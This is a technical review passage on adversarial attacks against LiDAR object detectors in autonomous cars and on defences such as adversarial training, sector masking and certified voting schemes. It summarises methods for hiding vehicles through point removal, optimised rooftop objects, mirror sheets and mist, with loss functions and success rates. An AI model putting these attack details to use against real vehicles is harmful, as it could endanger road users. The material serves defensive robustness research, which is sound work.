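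Most of these errors, like phantoms, don't show up in average precision. A defender should count the real objects that the defence rejects in six or more consecutive frames, with separate counts for dark vehicles, partly hidden vehicles and pedestrians close to larger objects. Lowering a suspicious box's confidence instead of deleting it would also let the car slow down while other sensors check whether the object is real.

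## Training against deleted returns

An attack that deletes returns can make a car drive into a real object, whereas a phantom object can make it brake unnecessarily. An attacker can remove a few points that the detector depends on, push an object's points out of its box, or empty a whole angular sector of the scan, and each method needs its own training examples.

Random dropout, a common augmentation, thins the whole scan evenly, so every object keeps its outline. Another, beam dropping, removes whole rows of the range image. *MAELi* (2022), a pretraining method for LiDAR networks, can keep only every second row and column, which makes an object look farther away. The table shows what each change would do to a car that returns 500 points.

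| Change | What remains of the car | What happens around it |
|---|---|---|
| Random dropout of 90% | About 50 points over the whole car | The whole scan thins equally |
| Every second row and column kept | About 125 evenly spaced points | The whole scan thins equally |
| 50 critical points removed | 450 points, with gaps where the detector relies on them most | Nothing changes |
| 200 points displaced | 300 points in place | 200 stray points appear along the same rays |
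| Sector emptied at 97% | About 15 points | The road and background in the sector almost vanish |

### Removing critical points

*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes detachment as dropping the points that most influence the detector's prediction. Zhang, Hou and Yuan used the matching augmentation, gradient-based deletion, in training. Gkillas and colleagues test with a similar attack that removes a total of 0.5 to 1.5% of the scan over ten rounds.

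Limiting deletions to a percentage of the whole scan is awkward for training, because the attack could erase a few objects completely and leave the rest alone. On a Waymo scan, 1% is about 1,800 points, which is more than the combined returns from four average KITTI cars at 15 to 20 metres. A limit for each object, such as 10% of its points, would prevent the attack from erasing any object completely. The defender should also confine the deletions to one angular window, since a spoofer can't reach points all around the sensor.

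PointDrop replaces the gradient with a second network that learns which points to delete. According to *Feature-based model selection for object detection from point cloud data* (2022), PointDrop trains this network jointly with the detector to make the detector more robust on sparse clouds. *Advancements in Point Cloud Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2023) warns that deleting too many key points can produce unrealistic objects, especially small ones.

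### Moving points out of the box

In the object removal attacks that Hau and colleagues simulated in 2021, the attacker randomly selects up to 200 of an object's points within a 10-degree window and moves each one a random distance farther along its ray. This doesn't reduce the number of points in the scan.

They attacked the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in 3,769 KITTI scenes, one class at a time. They used PointRCNN and Point-GNN, a detector that links neighbouring points in a graph. The table gives average precision at moderate difficulty.

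| Detector | Class | Clean | 10 points moved | 60 points moved | 200 points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | Car | 78.6 | 65.1 | 48.0 | 31.1 |
| PointRCNN | Pedestrian | 54.9 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| PointRCNN | Cyclist | 56.3 | 39.0 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| Point-GNN | Car | 88.8 | 78.3 | 53.7 | 28.0 |
| Point-GNN | Pedestrian | 70.3 | 70.3 | 48.1 | 26.6 |
| Point-GNN | Cyclist | 64.4 | 64.2 | 27.0 | 3.7 |

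The 200-point column includes both partial and complete removal. At 20 to 25 metres, moving 200 points leaves almost nothing of an average KITTI car, while at 5 to 10 metres it affects only about a tenth of the car's points. Hau and colleagues found that recall fell much less for nearby objects.

To imitate the attack in training, the defender keeps the object's label and moves some of the object's points along their rays by random distances of metres, rather than the centimetres used to model range errors.

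If every augmented example has a trail of stray points behind a labelled car, the detector may learn that the trail itself indicates a car. It would then miss a car whose points an attacker had pushed 30 metres back, and report cars wherever stray points occur naturally. The training set should therefore use a wide range of displacement distances and include displaced patches of road and wall with no object in front of them.

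### Which points a detector needs

You, Hau and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients*, looked for the parts of a car that matter most to PointPillars. A point's gradient on a single scan can be misleading, so they used integrated gradients, which add up the gradient while the object's points move from a base position b to their real positions x. The contribution of point j is

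$$C_j = (x_j-b)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j}\, s\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

where s is the detector's score for the object. They approximated the integral in 25 steps and added up the results from 400 KITTI scenes to make one overhead map of a car. Most of the positive contributions lie along the edges of the box. The centre contributes less, and some of it lowers the score. This is partly because a LiDAR records only surfaces, so few points lie in the middle.

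They then restricted the attack to "virtual patches", regions of the box chosen with the help of the map. Moving 200 points in a patch up to 2 metres nearer or farther hid 91 to 94% of cars 5 to 8 metres away. The same shifts applied to random points from the whole box hid 94.4%. The patches reduce the area an attacker has to hit (by at least half for a car 5 metres long) but not the number of points. Choosing the most critical points within a patch first didn't consistently help. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 cars, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance.

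The direction of movement made a larger difference. Moving 200 random points only away from the sensor, as in the 2021 attack, hid 74.1% of the cars, compared with 94.4% when points could move either way. Stray points in front of a car therefore seem to interfere with detection themselves, and a detector trained only on missing points would not learn to handle them. The patches also reduced recall from 98.2% to between 60.2% and 70.4% on three detectors that You and colleagues hadn't used to design them.

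You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, used the maps to choose which one-degree sectors to attack. Attacking the 30 most critical sectors made PointPillars miss nearly every KITTI car at 5 to 8 metres, while random selection required attacking all 50 sectors around the car. Deleting the points in those sectors worked about as well as shifting them. On nuScenes, attacking 20 sectors chosen from the map hid 96.6% of cars, compared with 73 to 78% for two earlier attacks on the centre of the car.

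They conclude that detectors concentrate their evidence in a few regions. The results for small objects support this less strongly. Three sectors were enough to hide 97% of pedestrians, but a person half a metre wide spans only 2.9 degrees at 10 metres, so three sectors could cover the whole body.

The maps could reduce the computation needed for training, because a defender could delete or displace points with a probability that rises with their contribution instead of computing an attack for every scan. One map might work for several detectors, since attacks using the map from PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, compared with 88.1% using SECOND's own map. The defender would have to recompute the map during training, because the detector may come to rely on other parts of the car.

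You et al. suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy but did not test it. They instead tested dropping sectors at random, and report that dropping 10 of the 30 attacked sectors reduced the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 59.1%. It is hard to see how deleting more of the scan could help the detector find a car again. The result makes more sense if "dropping" a sector meant sparing it from the attack, in which case it isn't a defence.

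### Masking whole sectors

Sector masking imitates the laser attacks that remove 90 to 100% of the points in a window. The defender picks a direction φ₀, a width W and a removal rate p, then deletes each point whose azimuth lies within W/2 of φ₀ with probability p. Some masks should replace the deleted returns with random ranges, because real removal attacks can leave noise. Others should cut through objects. *Towards Streaming LiDAR Object Detection with Point Clouds as Egocentric Sequences* (2025), which introduced PHiM, notes that a detector may miss an object split between two sectors or report it twice.

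In *Occluded nuScenes*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) provide scripts that remove all LiDAR points from a sector of a chosen width, such as 30, 60 or 90 degrees, and separate scripts for uniform dropout. The sectors point to the front, back, left or right of the car, so a defender would have to aim them at objects instead. Kumar and colleagues did not train a detector on the masked scans. They report that one detector's mAP fell from 56.6 to 48.6 under occlusion, but that detector also uses cameras, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of missing LiDAR points.

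Researchers have used sector masking more often for pretraining. *Sense Less, Generate More* (Tayebati, Tulabandhula and Trivedi, 2024) hides narrow angular sectors that make up most of a scan and trains a network to predict which hidden voxels are occupied. The network is then fine-tuned as a detector on labelled scans. Pretraining raised CenterPoint's mAP on Waymo from 64.5 to 67.2 with a fifth of the training data. With all the data, PV-RCNN gained only about half a point.

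They also found that accuracy began to fall only when pretraining masked more than 92% of the scan, and inferred that a sensor needs to measure just 8% of its surroundings. That doesn't follow, because masking during pretraining doesn't show how well the detector works when sectors are missing during driving.

*Masked Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Pre-training on Lidar Point Clouds* (2022) describes another pretraining method, which resembles an attack even less. It hides 70% of the occupied voxels at random and represents each hidden one with a learned marker. These markers show the network where points are missing, and a removal attack leaves none.

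No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a detector on emptied sectors and then tested it against removal attacks. The closest result comes from ATLAS, whose occupancy module, LOT, hardly helped when an attack emptied a 20-degree sector.

### When no shape remains

The car in the earlier example, which returns 500 points, keeps about 50 if an attack removes 90% of them, 15 if it removes 97%, and none if it removes them all. Without an attack, the same car would return 50 points from about three times as far away, and 15 from nearly six times as far.

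Detectors already learn to find distant cars from very few points, so they may be able to learn to find a nearby car after most of its points are deleted. In ATLAS, PTT still found about a third of the target vehicles at 97% removal, although the test's 10-degree window is too narrow to cover a nearby car. Training should include many removal rates between 90 and 99%, because small changes within that range greatly change the number of remaining points.

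When 100% of a sector's returns are deleted, the network has no shape to learn from, because the scan is the same whether the sector held a car, a pedestrian or an empty road. As with contradictory phantom labels, the best confidence for the network to output is the share of identical training examples that contained a car. If the defender centres every mask on a car, the network learns to report a car in every sector with no returns. If the masks are placed at random and one in twenty covers a car, the best confidence is 0.05, which is too low to produce a detection.

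Neither choice recovers the car's position or size. A defender could exclude from the loss any object with fewer than, say, five remaining points, so that training neither rewards nor penalises the network for detecting it.

### Recording missing returns

Missing returns carry information that a point list doesn't record directly. A part of the scene can contain no points for three reasons: a beam crossed it and hit something farther away, a nearer object blocked the beam, or the sensor sent a pulse and received no echo. Software can work out the first two by tracing rays to the recorded points, but not the third, because a pulse with no echo leaves no point to trace to.

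A range image can keep a cell for every pulse, including those with no echo. Cells without an echo need a separate flag, because the network could treat a range of zero as a surface at the sensor. If a dataset supplies only points, a defender who knows the scan pattern can sort them back into the grid and treat the empty cells as missing returns. However, some of those cells may have had real points that software already filtered out.

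Sky, glass and dark surfaces also cause missing returns, so the flag alone can't identify an attack. The beam's direction often rules out the sky. A beam pointing 5 degrees downward from a sensor 1.8 metres high should hit a flat road about 21 metres away. If it returns nothing, the cause could be a dark car, a wet road or an attack.

The shape of the gap may also help distinguish an attack from a dark car. Missing returns from a dark car follow its outline, while a removal attack can delete returns from road, cars and walls alike between two fixed angles. A large gap like this would also be visible in a point list, as a wedge of road with no points, so the flag matters more for narrow gaps and for sensors with widely spaced beams.

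Missing returns also help resolve a conflict with phantom training. Fifty points 15 metres away, with nothing in front of them, are too few for a real car, so training against phantoms would label them as false. After a removal attack, the same fifty points could be what remains of a real car. The rays between the points distinguish the two cases, because they reach the road behind a sparse phantom but return nothing or random ranges around a partly deleted car. Without this information, the two kinds of training would give almost identical inputs opposite labels. An attacker who adds a phantom and also removes the road behind it could still make the two cases look alike.

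For a sector with no returns, the most accurate output is that the area is unobserved. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) trains a network to estimate which area a sensor can currently observe and how uncertain that estimate is. It also shows that attacks can deceive earlier methods based on ray tracing and outlines. Planning software could use the network's estimate to treat the sector as unknown instead of free.

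### False alarms from thin evidence

Bushes, signs and fences can also return 15 points, so a detector trained to report cars from that few points may mistake them for vehicles. Suppose each scan contains 20 such clusters and the detector gets 1% of them wrong. At ten scans per second, that is two false alarms every second. The same bush may cause the same error in scan after scan, so tracking may remove fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent.

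Rules based on missing points have a similar problem. You et al. reimplemented a method that looks for the shadow of a hidden object and ran it on 7,481 unattacked KITTI scenes. It raised false alarms in 4,561 of them (61%), mostly because it classified naturally sparse background as shadows. The original implementation might do better, but even a much lower rate would be impractical on the road.

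Attackers can also exploit frequent alarms. If a car brakes whenever a sector goes empty, a spoofer can stop it without forming a convincing phantom. Braking is usually safer than driving into a hidden vehicle, but the defender has to count these stops as a drawback of the defence.

A defender could measure that cost by training three versions of the same detector, one with ordinary dropout, one with sector masks, and one with sector masks plus no-return flags. The defender would set their thresholds to give equal false alarms on clean scans, then compare recall at each removal rate. The tests should also include unattacked scans with wet roads, glass buildings and dark vehicles, because a detector trained on artificial gaps may report cars in natural gaps.

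## Training against real objects that hide a vehicle

An attacker can also hide a vehicle by putting a real object on it, and sensor countermeasures such as pulse fingerprinting can't detect this attack. To train against it, a defender has to search over shapes instead of points and simulate how the sensor would scan each shape.

### Optimising a mesh through simulated rays

The search usually represents the object as a mesh, a closed surface made of triangles, and moves the triangles' corners (vertices). Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed an early version called LiDAR-Adv. It takes the directions of its simulated rays from a real scan and places a point where each ray first meets the mesh. With the sensor at the origin, a ray in direction r that hits a triangle with vertex a and perpendicular n gives the point

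$$p = t\,r, \qquad t=\frac{n\cdot a}{n\cdot r}$$

Moving the triangle changes the distance t but not the direction r, so every point stays on its ray. The attack therefore doesn't need the projection step that PGD uses for freely moving points. As in the ray-casting described earlier, only the nearest point on each ray remains.

The object's size also limits how many points it can return. With the hypothetical scanner described earlier, an object 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre high returns at most about 570 points at 10 metres and 23 at 50 metres.

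The formula for t gives a gradient for each vertex, but the gradient does not account for rays that start or stop hitting the object as its outline changes. Some detectors also block the gradient, for example by recording only whether a cell contains a point. LiDAR-Adv replaces such steps with smooth approximations. A genetic algorithm can instead use only the detector's outputs, keeping the most damaging meshes, mixing them and adding random changes.

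The attack also has to produce something that a person could make and mount. For a rooftop object, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, write each vertex coordinate, before any shift of the whole object, as

$$v = b\,\mathrm{sgn}(v_0)\,\sigma(z)$$

where v₀ is the starting coordinate, z is the number that the attack adjusts, and σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. The coordinate can never exceed the limit b, which is 0.7 metres horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically, so the object fits in a box of 1.4 by 1.4 by 1 metre. A second term in the loss penalises the squared distance between each vertex and the average of its neighbours, which discourages spikes. The whole object can slide up to 10 centimetres along the roof but can't sink into it or float above it.

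The main term in the loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{k} \mathrm{IoU}(y^*,y_k)\,\log(1-s_k)$$

Here y* is the car's true box, y_k is a box the detector proposes, s_k is its confidence, and IoU is the overlap between the two boxes. Minimising the sum lowers the confidence of every proposal that overlaps the car. Lowering the confidence of only the best proposal would not hide the car, because the next best would take its place.

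Cao and colleagues printed an object designed to go undetected itself, rather than to hide a vehicle, then put it on a road and drove past with a LiDAR. In this small test, Apollo's detector missed the object in all 36 frames, but it also missed a plain box of similar size in 6 of 18.

### A rooftop object that hides a car

Tu and colleagues started with a sphere of 162 vertices and optimised it as a single mesh over thousands of KITTI cars, so that it would work on new vehicles and in new scenes. They found each car's roof by fitting a computer model of a car to its points.

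They counted an attack as successful if the detector had found the car before but no longer produced a box overlapping it by more than 0.7, seen from above. The genetic algorithm gave these results against four detectors:

| Detector | Input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR, density version | Cells weighted by nearby points | 80.9% |
| PIXOR | Occupied and empty cells | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 57.5% |
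| PointRCNN | Individual points | 32.3% |

The shape caused most of the effect, since the original sphere, at the same size, had little impact on the density version of PIXOR. PointRCNN was most robust near the sensor, where the attack almost never worked. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, so a nearby car produces too many proposals for the attack to suppress. They also rebuilt PIXOR with pillars instead of occupied cells, and this change alone made it much more robust.

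Household objects on the roof also hid cars from PIXOR. An unaltered canoe hid 26.9% of cars, and an unaltered couch hid 23.3%. Moving the objects' vertices by up to 3 centimetres raised these figures to 59.5% and 68.6%, although a separate classifier still recognised the objects as a canoe and a couch.

All of these results come from simulation. The detectors did not use intensity, so the results don't account for the object's material. Tu and colleagues also describe adding the object's points to the scan without deleting the returns behind it, which a real object would block. A defender who copies the method should delete those returns, as is done when pasting cars into a scan.

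### Random objects against optimised ones

Tu and colleagues then trained PIXOR in two ways. The simpler method puts a random closed shape on one car in every scan, made by connecting 50 to 200 random vertices into a solid block and cutting pieces from the outside. The second method is adversarial training. Fully optimising the mesh for each detector update would have taken too much computation, so this method updates the mesh once per detector update and starts again from a new random shape every 30 steps.

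The table shows how often each object hid a car. For the free shape, Tu and colleagues optimised a new mesh against each trained detector, which makes the test adaptive. They don't say whether they did the same for the household objects.

| Rooftop object | Ordinary training | Random objects | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
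| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bike | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

For the free shape, training with random objects achieved about 95% of the improvement from adversarial training. The remaining gap of 3.6 percentage points could be due to chance, because two ordinary PIXOR models that differed only in their random starting values had success rates of 77.3% and 72.1%. But adversarial training did better on all seven objects, so it probably helps slightly more. Average precision on clean scans was 74.4 with ordinary training, 74.9 with random objects and 74.0 with adversarial training.

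A defender should start with random objects, because training on them doesn't require running an attack and barely reduces accuracy. The random shapes should include long, thin ones, since the canoe, which at 3.5 metres is much longer than the other objects, remained the most effective after both kinds of training.

### Deforming the car itself

Unusual cars can cause similar failures without any attacker. In *3D-VField*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021) use an attack to create training examples that resemble damaged or unfamiliar vehicles. They fill a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, spaced 20 centimetres apart and each at most 30 centimetres long, and adjust the arrows' directions and lengths to lower PointPillars' confidence on KITTI cars. Each point on a car then moves according to the two nearest arrows, but only along its laser ray.

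One set of displacement vectors works on many cars, so the defender doesn't need a separate attack for each car. Lehner and colleagues learn separate sets for 12 ranges of orientation and deform one randomly chosen car per training scan. Deforming more cars hurt performance, and when they deformed every car, average precision on KITTI fell from 77.1 to 59.3 because the detector never trained on a normal one.

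They trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo and on CrashD, a simulated dataset of normal and rare cars, with and without crash damage. The table gives average precision.

| Detector | Training | KITTI | Waymo | CrashD, normal and undamaged | CrashD, rare and damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Ordinary | 77.1 | 40.9 | 65.2 | 22.5 |
| PointPillars | 3D-VField | 77.1 | 44.6 | 68.0 | 30.4 |
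| SECOND | Ordinary | 78.7 | 42.5 | 72.7 | 32.8 |
| SECOND | 3D-VField | 78.6 | 43.5 | 76.5 | 36.1 |
| Part-A² | Ordinary | 79.2 | 49.8 | 83.1 | 52.3 |
| Part-A² | 3D-VField | 79.3 | 56.1 | 88.8 | 61.3 |

The CrashD gains mostly reflect better-fitting boxes. Ordinary PointPillars found 98% of the rare, damaged cars at a required overlap of 0.5, but only 40% at 0.7. With 3D-VField, the figures were 99% and 51%. On normal, undamaged cars, the method also reduced the number of false boxes, defined as those that overlapped no car by even 0.1, from 4,069 to 419.

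A weaker attack produced better training data than the strongest one. The strongest, an earlier attack, hid 99.8% of cars by distorting them beyond recognition, but PointPillars trained on its output scored 40.5 on Waymo, slightly below ordinary training. Training on random arrows gave 41.6. The learned arrows hid 63.4% of cars and gave the best result, 44.6, probably because the deformed cars were difficult but still plausible.

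Lehner and colleagues tested the trained detector only against attacks that used the same kind of deformation. Their training lowered the attack's success rate against PointPillars from 63.4% to 21.8%. Training with random arrows lowered it only to 60.0%, so nearly all the protection came from the optimisation, unlike with rooftop objects.

These results don't show protection against a rooftop object, because shifting a car's existing points by up to 30 centimetres doesn't reproduce a metre-high object above it. A defender would need to train on both shifted points and rooftop objects. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), a longer version of the work, also generates adversarial intensity values, which weren't part of the rooftop experiments.

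### Cars of unfamiliar size

Most labelled cars in driving datasets are similar in size. *ScAR* (Lu and Radha, 2023) exploits this by enlarging or shrinking cars in the scan together with their labelled boxes. Its "blind" attack applies the same change to every car without any knowledge of the detector. A second attack uses the distribution of sizes in the dataset, and a third queries the detector to find the smallest change that makes it fail on each car.

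The defence replaces the narrow range of sizes with an even spread, either 20% or 40% above and below the average. A blind attack that changed sizes by 20% cut SECOND's average precision on KITTI from 75.0 to 19.4. After training on the 40% spread, SECOND scored 75.5 on clean scans and 75.6 under attack. PointPillars improved from 26.8 to 72.4 under attack, and its score on clean scans fell by 0.9 points.

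The recall of SECOND shows how far the protection extends:

| Change in size | Ordinary training | Trained on ±20% | Trained on ±40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 49.1% |
| −20% | 17.5% | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| −10% | 60.5% | 68.9% | 66.3% |
| +10% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| +20% | 48.6% | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| +40% | 7.4% | 21.8% | 66.2% |

Training on sizes within 20% of the average gives almost no protection against a 40% reduction. The defender has to decide in advance which sizes are plausible, as with the feasible set for spoofing.

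However, "hidden" is too strong a word for many of these failures. Suppose a car grows by 20% in every dimension and the detector puts a normal-sized box centred on it. The overlap is 1/1.2³, or 0.58, so the car counts as missed. At 10%, the overlap is 0.75 and the car counts as found. This matches the sharp drop between 10% and 20% in the table. The planning software would still receive a box in the right place, but the box would understate the car's length by about 17%.

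Nobody can shrink a real car on the road, so ScAR mainly tests how detectors handle unfamiliar vehicles. Lu and Radha trained without the usual data augmentation, which may have made the ordinary detectors look more fragile than those in use.

### Mirror sheets, mist and smoke

A gap in the points can also deceive a detector. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) laid a mirror sheet flat on a road. The sheet reflected the laser away and left an empty patch like the shadow behind a car, and the detector reported a car there. This attack creates a phantom car rather than hiding a real one, but its cause matters for training.

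In the physical test, PointPillars detected the false car in every frame at 10 metres and in 98% of frames at 15 metres, but never at 5, 20 or 25 metres. SECOND detected it in 98% of frames at 10 metres and rarely or never at the other distances. In simulation, PointRCNN was not vulnerable.

Kobayashi and colleagues trace the failure to KITTI's labels. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no LiDAR points in their boxes and about 10% have ten or fewer, because annotators labelled even cars they could see only in the camera image. A detector trained on these labels can learn to treat a gap in the road's LiDAR points as evidence of a car. The attack failed against PointPillars models trained on the nuScenes or Lyft driving datasets, which label only objects with LiDAR points. Relabelling KITTI by a similar rule made the attack much less effective.

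Removing empty boxes from the labels is therefore a defence that takes little effort. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that such labels help a system keep track of cars that briefly disappear from view. A defender could keep them for the tracker and exclude them from the single-scan detector's loss.

They also propose BBValidator, a post-detection check that ignores the bottom few centimetres of each box and deletes the box if too few points remain. Ignoring 5 centimetres and requiring eight points removed the false car in all 111 attacked frames they tested, and average precision on KITTI hardly changed. They did not report an attack designed to pass the check. The check also conflicts with training against deleted returns. If an attack removes 99% of a car's 500 points, the detector may still recognise the car from the remaining five, but BBValidator would delete the box.

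Mist and smoke hide a car by blocking the laser beams, and their shape changes constantly. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded mist and smoke around a parked car and trained a network to generate similar point clouds. They added the generated clouds to KITTI and nuScenes scans, keeping only the nearest point on each ray. Mist hid 83 to 95% of the cars that 12 detectors had originally found, and smoke hid 76 to 93%.

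These rates apply to fairly dense mist on two sides of the car. With mist on only one side, the success rate against TED, one of the KITTI detectors, fell from 87% to 61%. The mist was not optimised against any detector, so the results are better evidence of the effect of occlusion than of a hidden weakness in the networks.

Zheng and colleagues also trained PV-RCNN on clean and misty scans and report better robustness, but they tested it only on clean scans. Average precision at moderate difficulty was 90.0 before and after. Adding mist to the training data therefore did little harm on clean scans, but the experiment did not test whether it helps in mist. Training could plausibly help where mist leaves part of the car visible.

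### Whether more varied data is enough

These failures may simply reflect gaps in the training data. KITTI contains few wrecks, very small cars, or cars with couches on their roofs. Training on random shapes removed most of the rooftop weakness, and training on a wider range of sizes removed most of the weakness to scaling. Neither method used an attack during training. The mirror attack also depended on how annotators had labelled one dataset.

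The opposing argument is that after each round of training, an attacker can search again for shapes that the detector still handles badly, and no finite set of examples covers them all. Tu and colleagues ran such a search after each kind of training. It still hid 10.8% of cars after adversarial training, and they suggest that a full optimisation at each training step might close the gap.

That result favours the data explanation, at least for rooftop objects. The new search reached only 10.8% in total, compared with 77.3% before training, so another damaging shape had become much harder to find. But the genetic algorithm may have missed better shapes. Tu and colleagues found that it performed about as well as a gradient attack on the density version of PIXOR, though they made that comparison before any defensive training.

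Random data probably works better when it covers more of the attacker's search space. Random shapes may cover rooftop objects well because a LiDAR records only a coarse outline. The 60.0% attack success rate after training with random arrows shows that they cover coordinated deformations of a whole car poorly.

A defender could separate the two explanations by repeating a cycle several times. In each round, they would train the model, optimise several new objects from different starting shapes, and add those objects to the training data for the next round. Each round should also test unoptimised objects and objects in places that the training never used, such as the bonnet. If optimised and unoptimised objects hide about the same share of cars, the attacker gains little from optimising, and more varied data would help the defender more. If optimised objects still hide a much larger share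 after several rounds, more random augmentation will not close the gap.

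## Guarantees for a bounded number of changed points

A defense that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one, as DUP-Net did. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated bound alters the model's prediction for a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test objects that the model classifies correctly with a certificate covering at least a given bound. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within that bound, whereas accuracy under one particular attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

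The two best-known certificates for point-cloud classifiers hold when an attacker changes a limited number of points, no matter how far each one moves. Both rely on splitting an object into small sets of points, classifying each set separately and taking a vote.

### Voting on random subsets

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) draws random subsets of k points from an object, classifies each subset, and outputs the most common label. If the attacker changes few points and k is small, most subsets contain only unchanged points, so the classifier's labels for them don't change.

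Let n be the number of points in the object, p₁ the probability that a random subset gets the winning label, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. If the attacker moves r points, the prediction provably stays the same when

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} < \frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

The left side is the chance that a subset contains at least one moved point. In the worst case, the prediction for every such subset switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice that chance. For deleted points, the left side only has to be smaller than p₁ − p₂, because deletion creates no new subsets that could be classified as the runner-up.

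If an attacker moves 30 of a cloud's 2,048 points, about 21% of the 16-point subsets contain a moved point. The winning class therefore needs a lead of more than 42 percentage points for the guarantee to hold.

There are too many possible subsets to classify them all, so Liu, Jia and Gong estimate the probabilities from 10,000 random subsets, with bounds that hold with 99.99% confidence. Up to one certificate in 10,000 could therefore be wrong. A car that classified 20 objects ten times per second could get a wrong certificate about every 50 seconds, though the error would matter only if an attacker exploited it.

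A network trained on whole objects classifies them poorly from only 16 points, so PointGuard trains on a random subset of each object's points, labelled with the object's class. This training uses no attacks and substantially raises certified accuracy.

### Voting on separate groups

PointGuard's subsets overlap, so one added point can appear in many of them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, instead put each point into exactly one group, which also removes the element of chance:

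1. Write the point's coordinates as text and apply MD5, a standard hash function that turns any text into a number that looks random.
2. Divide that number by the number of groups, m, and use the remainder as the group number.
3. Classify every group that contains at least one point.
4. Output the label with the most votes. If labels tie, choose the one with the smallest index in the list of classes.

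An added or deleted point affects one group. A moved point can affect two, because its new coordinates may hash to a different group. Let τ be 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for moves, so that t changes affect at most τt groups. Suppose the winning class has A votes and a rival has B. In the worst case, every affected group switches from the winner to the rival, and the winner still wins if

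$$A-\tau t \;\ge\; B+\tau t+e$$

where e is 0 if the winner has the smaller index and 1 if the rival does. The largest number of changes that the certificate covers is therefore

$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{A-B-e}{2\tau}\right\rfloor$$

taking the rival for which B + e is largest.

Suppose there are 400 groups, of which 300 vote for "car", 60 for the runner-up class and 40 for other classes. After 119 additions or deletions, the count is at worst 181 to 179, and "car" still wins. After 120, the count can be 180 to 180, and "car" wins the tie only if it has the smaller index. The certificate therefore covers 120 additions or deletions, or 60 moves, if "car" has the smaller index, and 119 additions or deletions, or 59 moves, otherwise.

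Zhang, Jia and colleagues prove that no larger bound holds for every possible base classifier. The bound also covers an attacker who knows the hash function and adjusts the last decimals of a point's coordinates until the point lands in a chosen group.

The proof treats every affected group as lost, so the network only has to be accurate on clean groups. Adversarial training could therefore weaken the certificate if it lowered that accuracy. PointCert instead splits each training object into its groups, gives every group the object's label, and trains on the labeled groups. A user who can't retrain the classifier can put a network in front of it that fills in the missing points, but this certifies fewer objects than training on groups.

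The table shows certified accuracy on ModelNet40 with PointNet as the base classifier. The last row follows from the voting formula, since adding or deleting a point affects half as many groups as moving one.

| Method | Change | Points changed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | Moved | 30 of 2,048 | 69.7% |
| PointGuard | Deleted | 50 of 2,048 | 73.4% |
| PointGuard | Deleted | 100 of 2,048 | 64.3% |
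| PointGuard | Deleted | 150 of 2,048 | 53.5% |
| PointCert | Any mixture | 50 of 10,000 | 79% |
| PointCert | Only added or only deleted | 100 of 10,000 | 79% |

An undefended PointNet scored 0% when an attack moved 30 points. DUP-Net kept 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% accuracy when one attack deleted 50, 100 and 150 points, respectively. PointGuard's guaranteed accuracy is only about 3 to 4 percentage points lower than these results from a single test.

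Liu, Jia and Gong report that PointGuard's clean accuracy is slightly below that of the undefended classifier. PointCert's clean accuracy must be at least 79%, because certified accuracy never rises as the bound on changed points grows. Using fewer groups raises clean accuracy, but each changed point then affects a larger share of the vote. With 400 groups, PointCert takes up to 0.51 seconds per object, about five times the duration of a typical LiDAR scan. PointGuard needs 10,000 passes through the classifier, though each pass processes only 16 points.

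Zhang, Jia and colleagues also report that PointGuard certifies no objects at 50 changed points. The cause is the subset size of 256, which they chose to match PointCert's clean accuracy. At that size, about 73% of subsets contain at least one of the 50 changed points, so no label's lead in the vote is large enough to certify. With subsets of 16, the share would be about 8%. In their tests, PointGuard tolerates more changed points with smaller subsets, but its clean accuracy falls well below PointCert's.

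A car can compute a PointCert certificate without the unaltered scan. If the certificate for the received object covers 119 point additions or deletions, and the attacker made no more than that, the classifier would give the original object the same label. That label could still be wrong, because the classifier may mislabel the original object too.

### Small shifts, rotations and deformations

These voting certificates fail if every point moves by a millimetre, because the bound counts all of them as changed. Randomised smoothing handles small shifts better. It adds random noise to every coordinate many times, takes a vote, and certifies a limit on the total distance the points move. It requires a fixed number of points and is weak against large moves. ModelNet40 objects fit in a cube whose longest diagonal is about 3.5 units, so certifying even one freely moved point needs a limit that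 large, which is seven times the typical noise of 0.5 used in the PointGuard comparison.

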